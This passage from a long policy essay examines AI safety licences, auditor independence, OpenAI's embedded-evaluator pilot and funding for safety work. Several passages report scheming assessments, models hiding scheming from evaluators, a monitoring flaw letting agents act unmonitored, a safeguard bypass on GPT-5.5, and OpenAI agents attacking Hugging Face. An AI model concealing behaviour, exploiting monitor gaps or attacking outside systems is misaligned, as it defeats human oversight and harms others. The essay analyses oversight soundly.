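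### How people treat the licences that already exist

No public licence for a widely used AI tool seems to require an outside audit, so there is no direct evidence on how often developers would comply. The closest evidence comes from licences that forbid harmful uses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, who favour such licences, counted 174,163 licensed model repositories on Hugging Face in January 2024 for *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024). The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) covered 1% of licensed repositories in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024, when only Apache 2.0 was more common. They ranked fourth by downloads, so the most popular models were less likely to use them.

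RAIL's growth has since slowed compared with that of permissive licences. In January 2024 there were about 63 RAIL repositories for every 100 under Apache 2.0. Critical Science Reading Group counted 77,022 models under the open RAIL licences in June 2025 and 288,171 under Apache 2.0, or about 27 for every 100. The two counts don't cover exactly the same licences, but that can't explain much of such a large fall.

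McDuff and colleagues also compared 77 clauses from seven licences and found that nearly all of them prohibited something. One clause in Llama 2's licence came closer to requiring a safety practice, since it barred users from failing to tell people about known dangers of their AI system. The study measured how often developers chose these licences, but not whether anyone obeyed them.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, studied what happens to a model's licence when programmers build the model into their own software. They took 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned them. They then analysed the structure of the code to exclude files that mentioned a model without calling it, which left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. Finally, they compared each model's licence with the licences in the repositories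 that used it.

The model's licence conflicted with the repository's in 35.5% of 362,424 links between the two, under the researchers' rules. In about 85% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, typically with use restrictions, and the repository had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of links from models with machine-learning licences led to a repository that kept a licence of that kind, compared with 25.3% for copyleft licences.

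The conflict rate fell from 35.5% to 3.2% when Jewitt and colleagues applied a European Commission compatibility table to the same links, and to 1.1% with a table from an earlier study. They argue that the older tables miss the duties in AI licences, in particular the duty to include the original terms with any application. That criticism is fair, but 35.5% is probably still too high as an estimate of legal breaches. A repository may contain only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face. In that case, its author hasn't distributed the model, and anyone who runs the code gets the model from a page that shows its licence. The 35.5% figure also doesn't measure how many people used a model for a forbidden purpose.

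Most of these programmers apparently didn't include a copy of the licence, even though doing so is free. This suggests that later users can easily miss a licence's restrictions. A user who never sees the audit term is unlikely to pay for an audit.

Owners have rarely tried to enforce these terms. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use term by December 2024. Yet people were openly using image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent, which almost all the licences ban. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that offered such images, but the suit relied on California's unfair competition law. Between then and late 2026, no court seems to have ruled on whether a safety condition in a public AI licence is binding. Companies may have settled some disputes privately.

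Owners act more readily when they control access to a tool. OpenAI didn't need a court order to suspend a developer in January 2024 for building a chatbot that imitated a presidential candidate. In December 2024 Microsoft sued people it accused of using stolen customer credentials to get into its hosted AI service and make harmful images. That case depended largely on unauthorised access, which someone who downloads an open tool doesn't need.

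### Whether the threat has to be real

In July 2023, Kate Downing, a lawyer who works on open-source software, published a post titled *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"*. Henderson and Lemley cite her among those who had already questioned whether responsible-use terms could be enforced. Tally is an example of how the two aims conflict. The nonprofit can't tell who owes it an audit if anyone can download Tally anonymously, but if everyone has to register and prove that they comply, the tool is no longer open in the usual sense.

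Critical Science Reading Group summarises related objections from Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement. He thinks a ban on illegal uses adds nothing to the law, and that states and businesses with powerful lobbies would ignore a ban on harmful but legal uses. The first objection doesn't apply to an audit that no law requires, but the second applies fully to a developer powerful enough not to fear a charity.

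Defenders reply that these licences can work without many lawsuits. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an early proposal, described them as both legally enforceable and a way to establish norms alongside legislation. Critical Science Reading Group adds that large organisations with good lawyers will comply to avoid expensive litigation and damage to their reputation. Henderson and Lemley partly agree. They accept that terms a court wouldn't enforce may still influence corporate users, and cite research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel they should keep to unenforceable contracts.

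Google's ban on AGPL code is good evidence that company lawyers take licences seriously without waiting to be sued. But Google responded to the licence by avoiding the software, so the defenders' reply works only for a tool that the company would find hard to replace.

This approach works best where a developer sells to large, cautious customers. A hospital's own contract can require Norcross to confirm that it holds a current safety certificate. If that is false, the hospital may have real losses and a legal department to pursue them, so enforcement no longer depends on a charity that gave its software away.

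A start-up with no such customers has less to worry about at first. It may have to correct the breach later, when an investor or buyer has lawyers check the start-up's software licences, but by then the unaudited model may have been on sale for a year.

A safety condition is harder to enforce against large AI laboratories. They have plenty of lawyers and reputations to protect, but they can use a tool in private or write their own version. Norms might still influence them through their staff. An engineer who knows that the licence requires an audit can object inside the company if it skips one, and her complaint is clearer than if the company had merely been careless. Her objection is still much weaker than a customer's demand for a certificate, and it depends on managers listening.

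The reply applies poorly to individual programmers, and worst to deliberate wrongdoers. Most of these programmers have no legal department or corporate customers, and the missing licences on GitHub suggest that many don't read the terms or don't think they matter.

Safety researchers may be the most easily deterred. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence forbids users from circumventing the model's safety measures, which is how researchers test them, and makes no exception for good-faith research. Henderson and Lemley warn that such terms can discourage honest testing without stopping malicious users. Tally's licence avoids some of this harm because its condition applies only to companies that train expensive models, but researchers at those companies would still have to ask the companies' lawyers.

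## Whether profit pulls safety work off course

The value of a licence that requires an outside audit depends on how good the auditor is. If Norcross could choose and pay the firm that audited its model, the firm would have a reason to be lenient. Many people would trust a nonprofit more than a company to resist that incentive, and they similarly worry that profit could influence companies that build safety tools.

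The disputed claim is that a company will drop safety work that a nonprofit under the same pressures would keep. A list of safety companies that changed direction wouldn't prove this, because nonprofits change direction too. A finding that companies do less safety work wouldn't prove it either, since the founders who care most about money may be the most likely to start a company. A fair test would randomly assign legal forms to similar teams with the same customers and the same shortage of cash, then check which teams still did their original work five years later. Nobody seems to have run such a test for AI safety, so the evidence comes from other industries and a handful of AI organisations.

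### How safety work could drift

Hobbhahn worried that a company selling safety evaluations would find that laboratories pay more for capability tests or training environments. A training environment is a simulated task, such as fixing a bug in a made-up program, with an automatic score that a developer can use to train a model. A safety evaluation often has nearly the same parts. A team that tests whether an agent will sabotage a program already has the program, the agent's tools and the scoring code, so it could sell them for training with little extra work.

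Profit may be especially likely to pull founders who care about safety off course. A commenter argued this in reply to *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, a forum post by someone at Coordinal Research, which works on automating safety research. According to the commenter, people in AI safety differ from most others in expecting very powerful AI and AI that does AI research, so when they look for a profitable idea that everyone else has missed, they tend to find it in those two areas. The commenter thinks these are also the areas where a start-up can do the most harm. Coordinal had been moving towards becoming a nonprofit, though the post's writer was still wondering whether a company would bring more money into the field.

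Nonprofits face similar pressures, but may respond differently.

| Pressure | What a company might do | What a nonprofit might do |
|---|---|---|
| Money is short | Sell capability tests or training environments | Switch to whatever research funders currently like |
| Few people need the tool | Sell something else to ordinary businesses | Keep working on a tool that nobody uses |
| A developer dislikes a test result | Soften the report to keep the client | Soften the report to keep its access or its funding |
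| A laboratory wants the team | Sell the company | Lose its staff, or sell its code at a fair price |

Some people with long experience of charities think most new ones make no progress on the problem they set out to solve. Supporters of nonprofits reply that an ineffective nonprofit at least does little damage, while a company with a popular product can speed up the development of dangerous systems. If they are right, comparing how often nonprofits and companies drift from their goals isn't enough, because companies could drift less often and still do more harm.

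Nonprofit status does less to stop evaluators from softening their reports than Glaeser and Shleifer's model suggests. In that model, a nonprofit's manager gains less from cutting corners because she can't keep the savings. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year from one developer and spends $900,000 of it on staff. If the evaluator is a company, its owner keeps the other $100,000 as profit, whereas a nonprofit has to spend it on its work. But if a harsh report loses the contract, either one has to find $900,000 elsewhere or lay people off.

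### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's emissions and reports them to the state's pollution regulator.

The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

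Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half the plants at random and changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
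3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers sent the same engineers to a sample of these plants too, and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put the plant within the legal limit, often only just. Under the new arrangement, these false readings fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and the plants there cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

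Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm reported more truthfully when the researchers had assigned it to a plant than when the plant had hired it. So the improvement can't be due only to the new system attracting more honest firms.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Repeat measurements wouldn't achieve much if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. Higher pay might not help either if a plant could quietly bribe an auditor whom nobody checked. The pay rise alone explains the results poorly, since honest work raised an auditor's costs by about 26,000 rupees while its average fee rose by only about 21,000.

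They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies disagreed more when the one paid by companies plausibly had more business to lose. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it supports the same conclusion in a very different industry.

All the auditors in the Gujarat trial were private firms, so it can't show whether nonprofit auditors would have been more honest under the old system. It does show that firms can become much more honest without a change in ownership. Measuring the effect of ownership would require comparing auditors with different legal forms under the same payment rules.

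### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators have the same basic conflict of interest as the Gujarat auditors when a developer can choose them, pay them and decide whether to rehire them. They may resist it better, since most have a public reputation and many of their staff took the job because they worry about AI. A Gujarat firm that sold audits for less than the cost of taking measurements probably had neither a public reputation nor staff with that kind of motivation.

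The remedy is harder to apply to AI evaluation. A second engineer can take another reading from the same chimney to check that the first was about right. But if an evaluator reports no sign that a model is scheming, a second team may also find nothing because the model has hidden its behaviour from both. Repeating the test can reveal a careless or dishonest evaluator, but not a mistake that every evaluator makes.

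Random checks also work better when there is a lot to check. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has a 20% chance of being rechecked, there is about an 89% chance that somebody will recheck at least one. For an evaluator who softens three reports in a year, the chance would be only 49%. A system for AI would probably need to recheck every important report, which would be expensive.

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas only a few organisations can evaluate the few frontier AI developers. Assigning evaluators at random might therefore sometimes mean choosing between two teams. The teams also have different skills, so a random choice could send an interpretability specialist to test how well an agent can break into computers.

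The plants in the trial cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. It could fine a plant or have its electricity cut off. If nobody can impose a serious penalty on an AI developer, a more honest evaluator may describe a danger more accurately without reducing it.

An AI evaluator also needs far more cooperation than a pollution auditor does, because it can't learn how a company trained a model from outside measurements. The developer has to provide the model, the records and the time of people who can explain them, so it could weaken a report by limiting that access, without threatening the evaluator's fee.

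### AI organisations that changed course

Researchers can take their work out of a nonprofit without any change to its charter. In 2025 several researchers left Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, to found Mechanize, a company that builds training environments meant to help automate ordinary jobs. The discussion around Coordinal's post began partly as a reaction to this news. Because Epoch was a nonprofit, nobody could sell shares in it, but its researchers could still take what they had learned into a company. This one case doesn't show whether more of them would have left a safety company, or whether the chance of owning shares in one would have kept them there.

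One commenter on Coordinal's post claimed that every for-profit founded by safety-conscious people had made the world less safe, but later limited the claim to companies building general frontier AI. Others said that Goodfire, which works on interpretability, and Gray Swan, which works on making models resistant to attack, were doing useful work. The commenters had strong opinions about individual companies, but none compared companies with nonprofits that had faced the same choices.

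According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable by staying separate. If the report is accurate, Goodfire's investors and founders passed up a large payment. But they might have expected a higher price later, so the refusal doesn't prove that they were putting safety first.

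A nonprofit's founders couldn't have kept such a payment, so of the ways profit might pull safety work off course, acquisition is the one where legal form matters most. One reader of Coordinal's post suggested also limiting the temptation by having a start-up sell somebody an option to buy it for $1 billion, so that its owners would gain nothing from making it worth more than that. But the option's holder could then buy a successful safety company for less than it was worth, and a laboratory might be the most eager bidder for the option.

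Apollo's results since its conversion give no clear sign that it has gone easier on developers. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its findings on each model. In December 2025, about six weeks before it announced the conversion, it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. In its later assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex, it reported a stronger ability to sabotage AI research than in earlier models, and near-perfect scores on its tests. On 5 February 2026, 16 days after the announcement, it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator eager to please its clients would be more likely to reassure them. But the models differed, so nobody can know what Apollo would have written about the later ones as a nonprofit.

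In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Critics of for-profit safety work predict this sort of retreat. Investors may have been part of the reason, but competition was too, and a nonprofit training similar models might also have argued that stopping alone would leave the lead to a less careful developer. No nonprofit laboratory of comparable size faced the same decision, so there is no direct comparison.

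OpenAI is the closest thing to a test of nonprofit control, because a nonprofit has controlled the company throughout its commercial growth, though under different terms since October 2025. California has sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general as alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" and counting 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the allegations are true, nonprofit control wasn't enough to prevent these problems, but OpenAI might have behaved worse without it.

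A nonprofit's influence may also depend on what it wants from its company. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who study how companies are organised, argue in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that OpenAI's restructuring changed its nonprofit's purpose. The nonprofit used to exist mainly to govern the company. It now looks more like the foundations that control Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg and give the profits from these competitive businesses to good causes. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for work such as health programmes and disease research, so OpenAI can justify a controversial defence contract as a way to pay for cures.

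Anthropic's trust takes no share of the profits, so Eldar and Ørberg think the company would find that argument harder to use. They see Anthropic's recent clash with the Pentagon as a sign that its structure narrows its choices. This is plausible, but the two companies also have different leaders, customers and histories, so one dispute can't isolate the effect of structure. Their argument does point out that a charity that depends on a company's profits has its own reason to want them to grow, a weakness in nonprofit control that a simple comparison of legal forms would miss.

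### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's recent dealings with outside evaluators allow a rough comparison of two companies and two nonprofits. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on a finished model come too late, because some of the worst dangers arise while a company is still training the model or using it internally. Apollo therefore wanted evaluators to work inside developers with access equivalent to an employee's.

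On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The main terms appear in thezvi's account and in the Mother Jones article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Legal form | Task | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | PBC | Check whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees it may speak to |
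| Goodfire | PBC | Examine models' internal workings during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Nonprofit | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about internal-only models |

thezvi considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator to be checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, but none of the four evaluators has that job. METR may set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selected. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, though both sides intend a longer one in early 2027.

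Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how a developer can limit an evaluator without asking for a more favourable report. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo receives relevant code, data and training records, and can query intermediate versions of a model, but its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, threaten security or expose intellectual property, though it agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavourable.

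Conversations with staff are also restricted. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety nonprofit Nightingale, told NPR that staff interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She also said that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

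Apollo Research won the valuable right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, including how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

Apollo soon used this freedom. In early December its head of research, Alexander Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as covering only one part of one model's training. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

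OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, with its transcripts and monitors, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge who is right.

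The dispute still counts against the simplest version of the claim that profit pulls safety work off course. Apollo is a company with investors, and it publicly criticised a major AI developer in the middle of a joint project. Transluce, a nonprofit, had also said at the start that its access wasn't comparable to an employee's. Both evaluators spoke up, and neither one's legal form was enough to secure the access that Altman had promised. The comparison covers only four evaluators, each doing a different job, so it can't detect a small effect of legal form, but nothing in the terms suggests a large one.

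### Who chooses, pays and controls access

Nonprofits had accepted tight restrictions before the November pilot. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to look for flaws in its monitoring of AI agents. They found several, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored.

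The exercise was useful because OpenAI learned of real weaknesses. But OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story, says the two nonprofits couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

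Removing the profit motive doesn't guarantee safety testers adequate access to the models they evaluate. AISI is a government body and doesn't need fees from the laboratories. It found a way around OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert effort, and OpenAI said it then fixed the problem. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test the final version to confirm the fix.

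Apollo Research's rules address some of the risks of being paid by the organisations it evaluates. It generally asks them to pay a fair market rate, but it refuses work where payment depends on the outcome. It won't take separate grants or investments from a developer it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that evaluation. These rules would stop a developer from buying a particular result, but not from choosing a more lenient evaluator next time, which was the central problem in Gujarat.

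Apollo's product, Watcher, creates another conflict. Apollo Research's home page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, says that companies use Watcher to monitor trillions of tokens (small chunks of text) from AI agents every month. Profit could push Apollo's findings in either direction. A frightening report about OpenAI's agents could help sell Watcher, but a quarrel with OpenAI might make it harder to keep Watcher working well with Codex. The page also includes praise for Apollo from an OpenAI co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist. Apollo could look less independent as a result, as would an accountancy firm that advertised with compliments from the companies it audited, however honest its work.

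Developers can also influence individual evaluators, for instance by offering them jobs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has rules on conflict disclosure and cool-off periods meant to limit this. Such rules are worth having, but in Gujarat 29% of readings at ordinary plants falsely showed compliance even though the regulator required recertification and rotation and could disqualify auditors. A law that only registers AI auditors or makes them declare their interests could fail in the same way if developers still choose and pay them.

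The evidence suggests that evaluators' independence depends less on legal form than on the rules about who selects them, who pays them and who decides what they can see. Nonprofit status still helps because it removes the owners' temptation to sell the organisation to a laboratory. The evidence on people who build tools is much weaker. The Gujarat trial studied people who report on others, whereas a company that writes monitoring software can drift away from safety work simply by building what its customers want.

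An AI version of the Gujarat system could build on the common fund in Tally's licence. An independent body would run the fund, set the scope of each assessment and pay a second team to repeat the most important parts. It would also have to decide what a developer could redact, because even a well-paid, carefully chosen evaluator is little help to the public if the developer can remove the evidence.

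Developers would object to giving outsiders access to their most valuable secrets, and companies already worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to a rival. The independent body could let a developer challenge a particular person on security grounds, as long as the developer gave written reasons and the body made the final decision. The body would also need enough money to give evaluators time to do the work. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the outside investigators had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often missed important details.

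## How structure and licence change access to capital

Supporters of safety companies often point to the size of the venture capital market. Venture investors spent $300 billion in the first three months of 2026. But Fritjofsson and Sellers (2026) point out in *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion* that $188 billion of that went to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo. A start-up that makes monitors for AI agents has to compete with every other kind of start-up for the rest.

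### Donors, governments and investors

Donors are giving much more to AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

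Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what 13 funders will give in 2026. Its figures add up to about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million for 2025. The list counts some money twice, because funders sometimes give to each other, and includes money that funders only intend to give. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the 2026 total, but by 1 November it hadn't published a list of its AI resilience grants. Much of the rest will go to policy work, courses and basic research, so only part of the total is available for tools.

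Government grants are smaller. The UK AI Security Institute runs a fund of over £27 million for alignment research, but companies and charities also contribute to it. In the United States, a joint programme called AI Forge offers university-led teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work. Governments also build or commission tools directly, as Britain has done with Inspect and ARIA's verification toolkit.

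Investment is harder to count because most totals for "AI safety" mix safety companies, which try to make AI models behave well or find out when they don't, with security companies, which protect computers, data and AI products from attackers. In *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market*, the market research firm New Market Pitch counted more than $817 million in 33 deals between early 2025 and early 2026, but that total includes security platforms. Five companies raised more than half the money. Goodfire, the interpretability company that makes Silico, raised $200 million in two rounds during that period, equal to almost a quarter of the total.

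The total grows quickly as the definition of security widens. Software Strategies Blog's *$3.6 Billion in Crunchbase funding, $96 Billion in M&A* (2026) covers ten start-ups working on security for AI agents. One company it discusses, Cyera, raised $1.4 billion in 2026. An earlier count by the same blog found 13 companies that specialised in securing AI systems. Together they had raised $414 million, less than 5% of the $8.5 billion in its wider cybersecurity total.

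A safety company can try to attract some of the security money by selling a tool that does both safety and security work. Apollo's Watcher, for example, looks for deception and stops coding agents from leaking passwords. The risk is that the company will spend its time on leaks because its investors and customers understand them better.

Donors now seem to provide more money than investors do for work that is mainly about safety. That weakens one of the main arguments for starting a company, although donors' willingness to fund research doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay to maintain software.

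### Recent grants and investment rounds

The largest recent grant went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that wants to use AI to speed up mathematical and experimental work on alignment. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Several funders supported the nonprofit FAR.AI, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

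Goodfire announced the larger of its two funding rounds in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) reports a much smaller round for Sequent, a London start-up whose tool searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules. Sequent appears to be separate from Resolution, which used to have the same name. The security company Armadin uses AI agents that behave like hackers to find a customer's weaknesses, and Reuters' *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn* (2026) gives the details of its round.

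| Recipient | When | Amount | Who provided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution (grant) | July 2026 | Up to $160 million | Coefficient Giving |
| Redwood Research (grant) | 2026 | More than $70 million over two years | Coefficient Giving |
| Epoch AI (grant) | 2026 | $68 million over three years | Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI (grants) | 2025 | More than $30 million | Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others |
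| Goodfire (shares) | February 2026 | $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion | B Capital and others |
| Sequent (investment) | November 2026 | $2.2 million | Metaplanet, Frachtis |
| Armadin (shares) | October 2026 | $255.5 million, at a valuation above $2.5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Accel and others |

Resolution could receive slightly more than Goodfire raised without giving up any ownership, while Goodfire's investors got about 12% of the company. In January, Hobbhahn had argued that investors might be a better source for the $10 million to $100 million that computing for automated safety research could cost. By July, a nonprofit had shown that a single donor could cover costs on that scale.

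He also guessed that venture capital moves much faster on average. Resolution waited six weeks between its first conversation with Coefficient and the final decision, while Coefficient approved $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman after 12 days. Other donors are much slower. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which the investor Jaan Tallinn organised his giving, closed its main 2026 round to applicants on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September. Venture investors can also be quick. The security company Corma raised $125 million three months after its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Corma Raises $125 Million to Scale AI Cybersecurity* (2026). Nobody seems to have tested his guess by comparing average waiting times for similar safety projects.

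Even $160 million doesn't eliminate the pay gap with frontier laboratories. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms but won't match the shares those laboratories offer.

### Depending on a few donors

Coefficient provided about 72% of the 2025 money in Manifund's table and is expected to provide about 54% in 2026. The drop looks encouraging, but it depends partly on the OpenAI Foundation and others giving as much as Manifund expects.

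There are also fewer independent donors than funds. Moskovitz, Coefficient's main backer, is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its 2026 main round, and Tallinn is paying for the rest. Both also support Lightcone Commons, a newer fund. A nonprofit with grants from all three funds might still depend mostly on two people. FAR.AI has done better than most at finding several backers, though Coefficient is one of them.

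A funder can use this influence without owning any part of the organisation it funds. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant because of a researcher's public statements, although it had already paid him an earlier one. SFF was within its rights, but an organisation with no other funder would struggle to survive a similar decision.

Donors often fund work that has no natural customer. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, said that organisations such as Redwood "clearly would not" exist without donations. In September 2026, Coefficient began looking for people to start more of them. In *Project Tailwind*, it asks for "philanthropic founders" who will do good that markets won't provide, and offers $200,000 to $2 million for the earliest projects and more than $200 million for the largest.

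Charities may receive far more money in future. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff had about $370 billion for philanthropy between them. If they gave away 10% of that in a year, charities would receive $37 billion. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the budget for scrutinising AI companies would then rise and fall with their share prices. That budget might shrink just when an accident had made scrutiny more urgent.

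A fall in AI share prices wouldn't necessarily leave safety work short of money. If prices halved, the same calculation would still yield $18.5 billion a year, ten times what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026, though most of it would probably go to other causes. The conflict of interest is harder to fix, because donors would own part of the companies their grantees were supposed to examine. The Astralis Foundation avoids this conflict by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, but a fund that refuses this money gives up what may soon be the largest source of funding.

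EA Funds, which has just launched a fund for early-stage AI safety projects, thinks the field will soon be short of organisations that can use the money well. This may be true of research overall, but it is less obviously true of maintenance, because Inspect Evals had an organisation, a team and users in 2025 but not enough money.

A company can usually approach more investors than a nonprofit can donors, so one refusal matters less. But investors who care about safety are also a small group. Juniper Ventures put money into both Apollo and Goodfire. Geoff Ralston runs the Safe AI Fund, which has backed a company that verifies where AI models are running and another that is developing insurance standards for AI agents. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he argues that safety won't grow large enough through philanthropy or regulation alone, but accepts that profit is unlikely to solve some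 of the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten human existence. A nonprofit working on those dangers would gain little from becoming a company if even sympathetic investors expected it to have no customers.

### What each kind of money costs

Founders have more options for raising money than taking donations or selling shares. The times in the table are rough estimates, and unusual deals can take much longer.

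| Kind of money | Who can use it | How soon it comes | Control given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Nonprofits, and companies that some funders accept | Days to six months | The recipient must spend it as agreed, and may need the funder to renew it |
| Recoverable grant | Nonprofits and companies | Weeks to six months | The recipient repays it if the project earns enough |
| Programme-related investment | Nonprofits and companies, for charitable work | Often several months | Depends on whether the foundation makes a loan or buys shares |
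| Loan | Anyone with steady income or property to pledge | Weeks to months | The lender may be able to take pledged property, including code |
| Convertible note | Companies | Days to weeks | Little at first, but the lender later gets shares |
| Shares | Companies | Usually several months | Votes, and often a board seat and vetoes |
| Revenue | Anyone with something to sell | When customers pay | None formally, but large customers can influence the work |

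A recoverable grant suits a project that might succeed commercially but could easily fail. Suppose a donor gives a team $500,000 to develop a monitor and asks for the money back only if sales pass $2 million a year. The team owes nothing if the monitor fails, and if it succeeds, the donor can use the repaid money to support somebody else.

A programme-related investment is a loan or share purchase that a US foundation makes for charitable ends and not mainly for return. If a foundation lends a nonprofit $2 million at 2% interest when a bank would charge 10%, the nonprofit saves $160,000 a year. The foundation can count the loan towards the amount US law requires it to pay out each year. It can also buy shares in a company this way, and those shares don't count towards the usual 20% limit on its holdings. But it must show that the investment serves a charitable purpose, and must monitor how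 a company uses the money. The legal work may not be worthwhile for a small investment.

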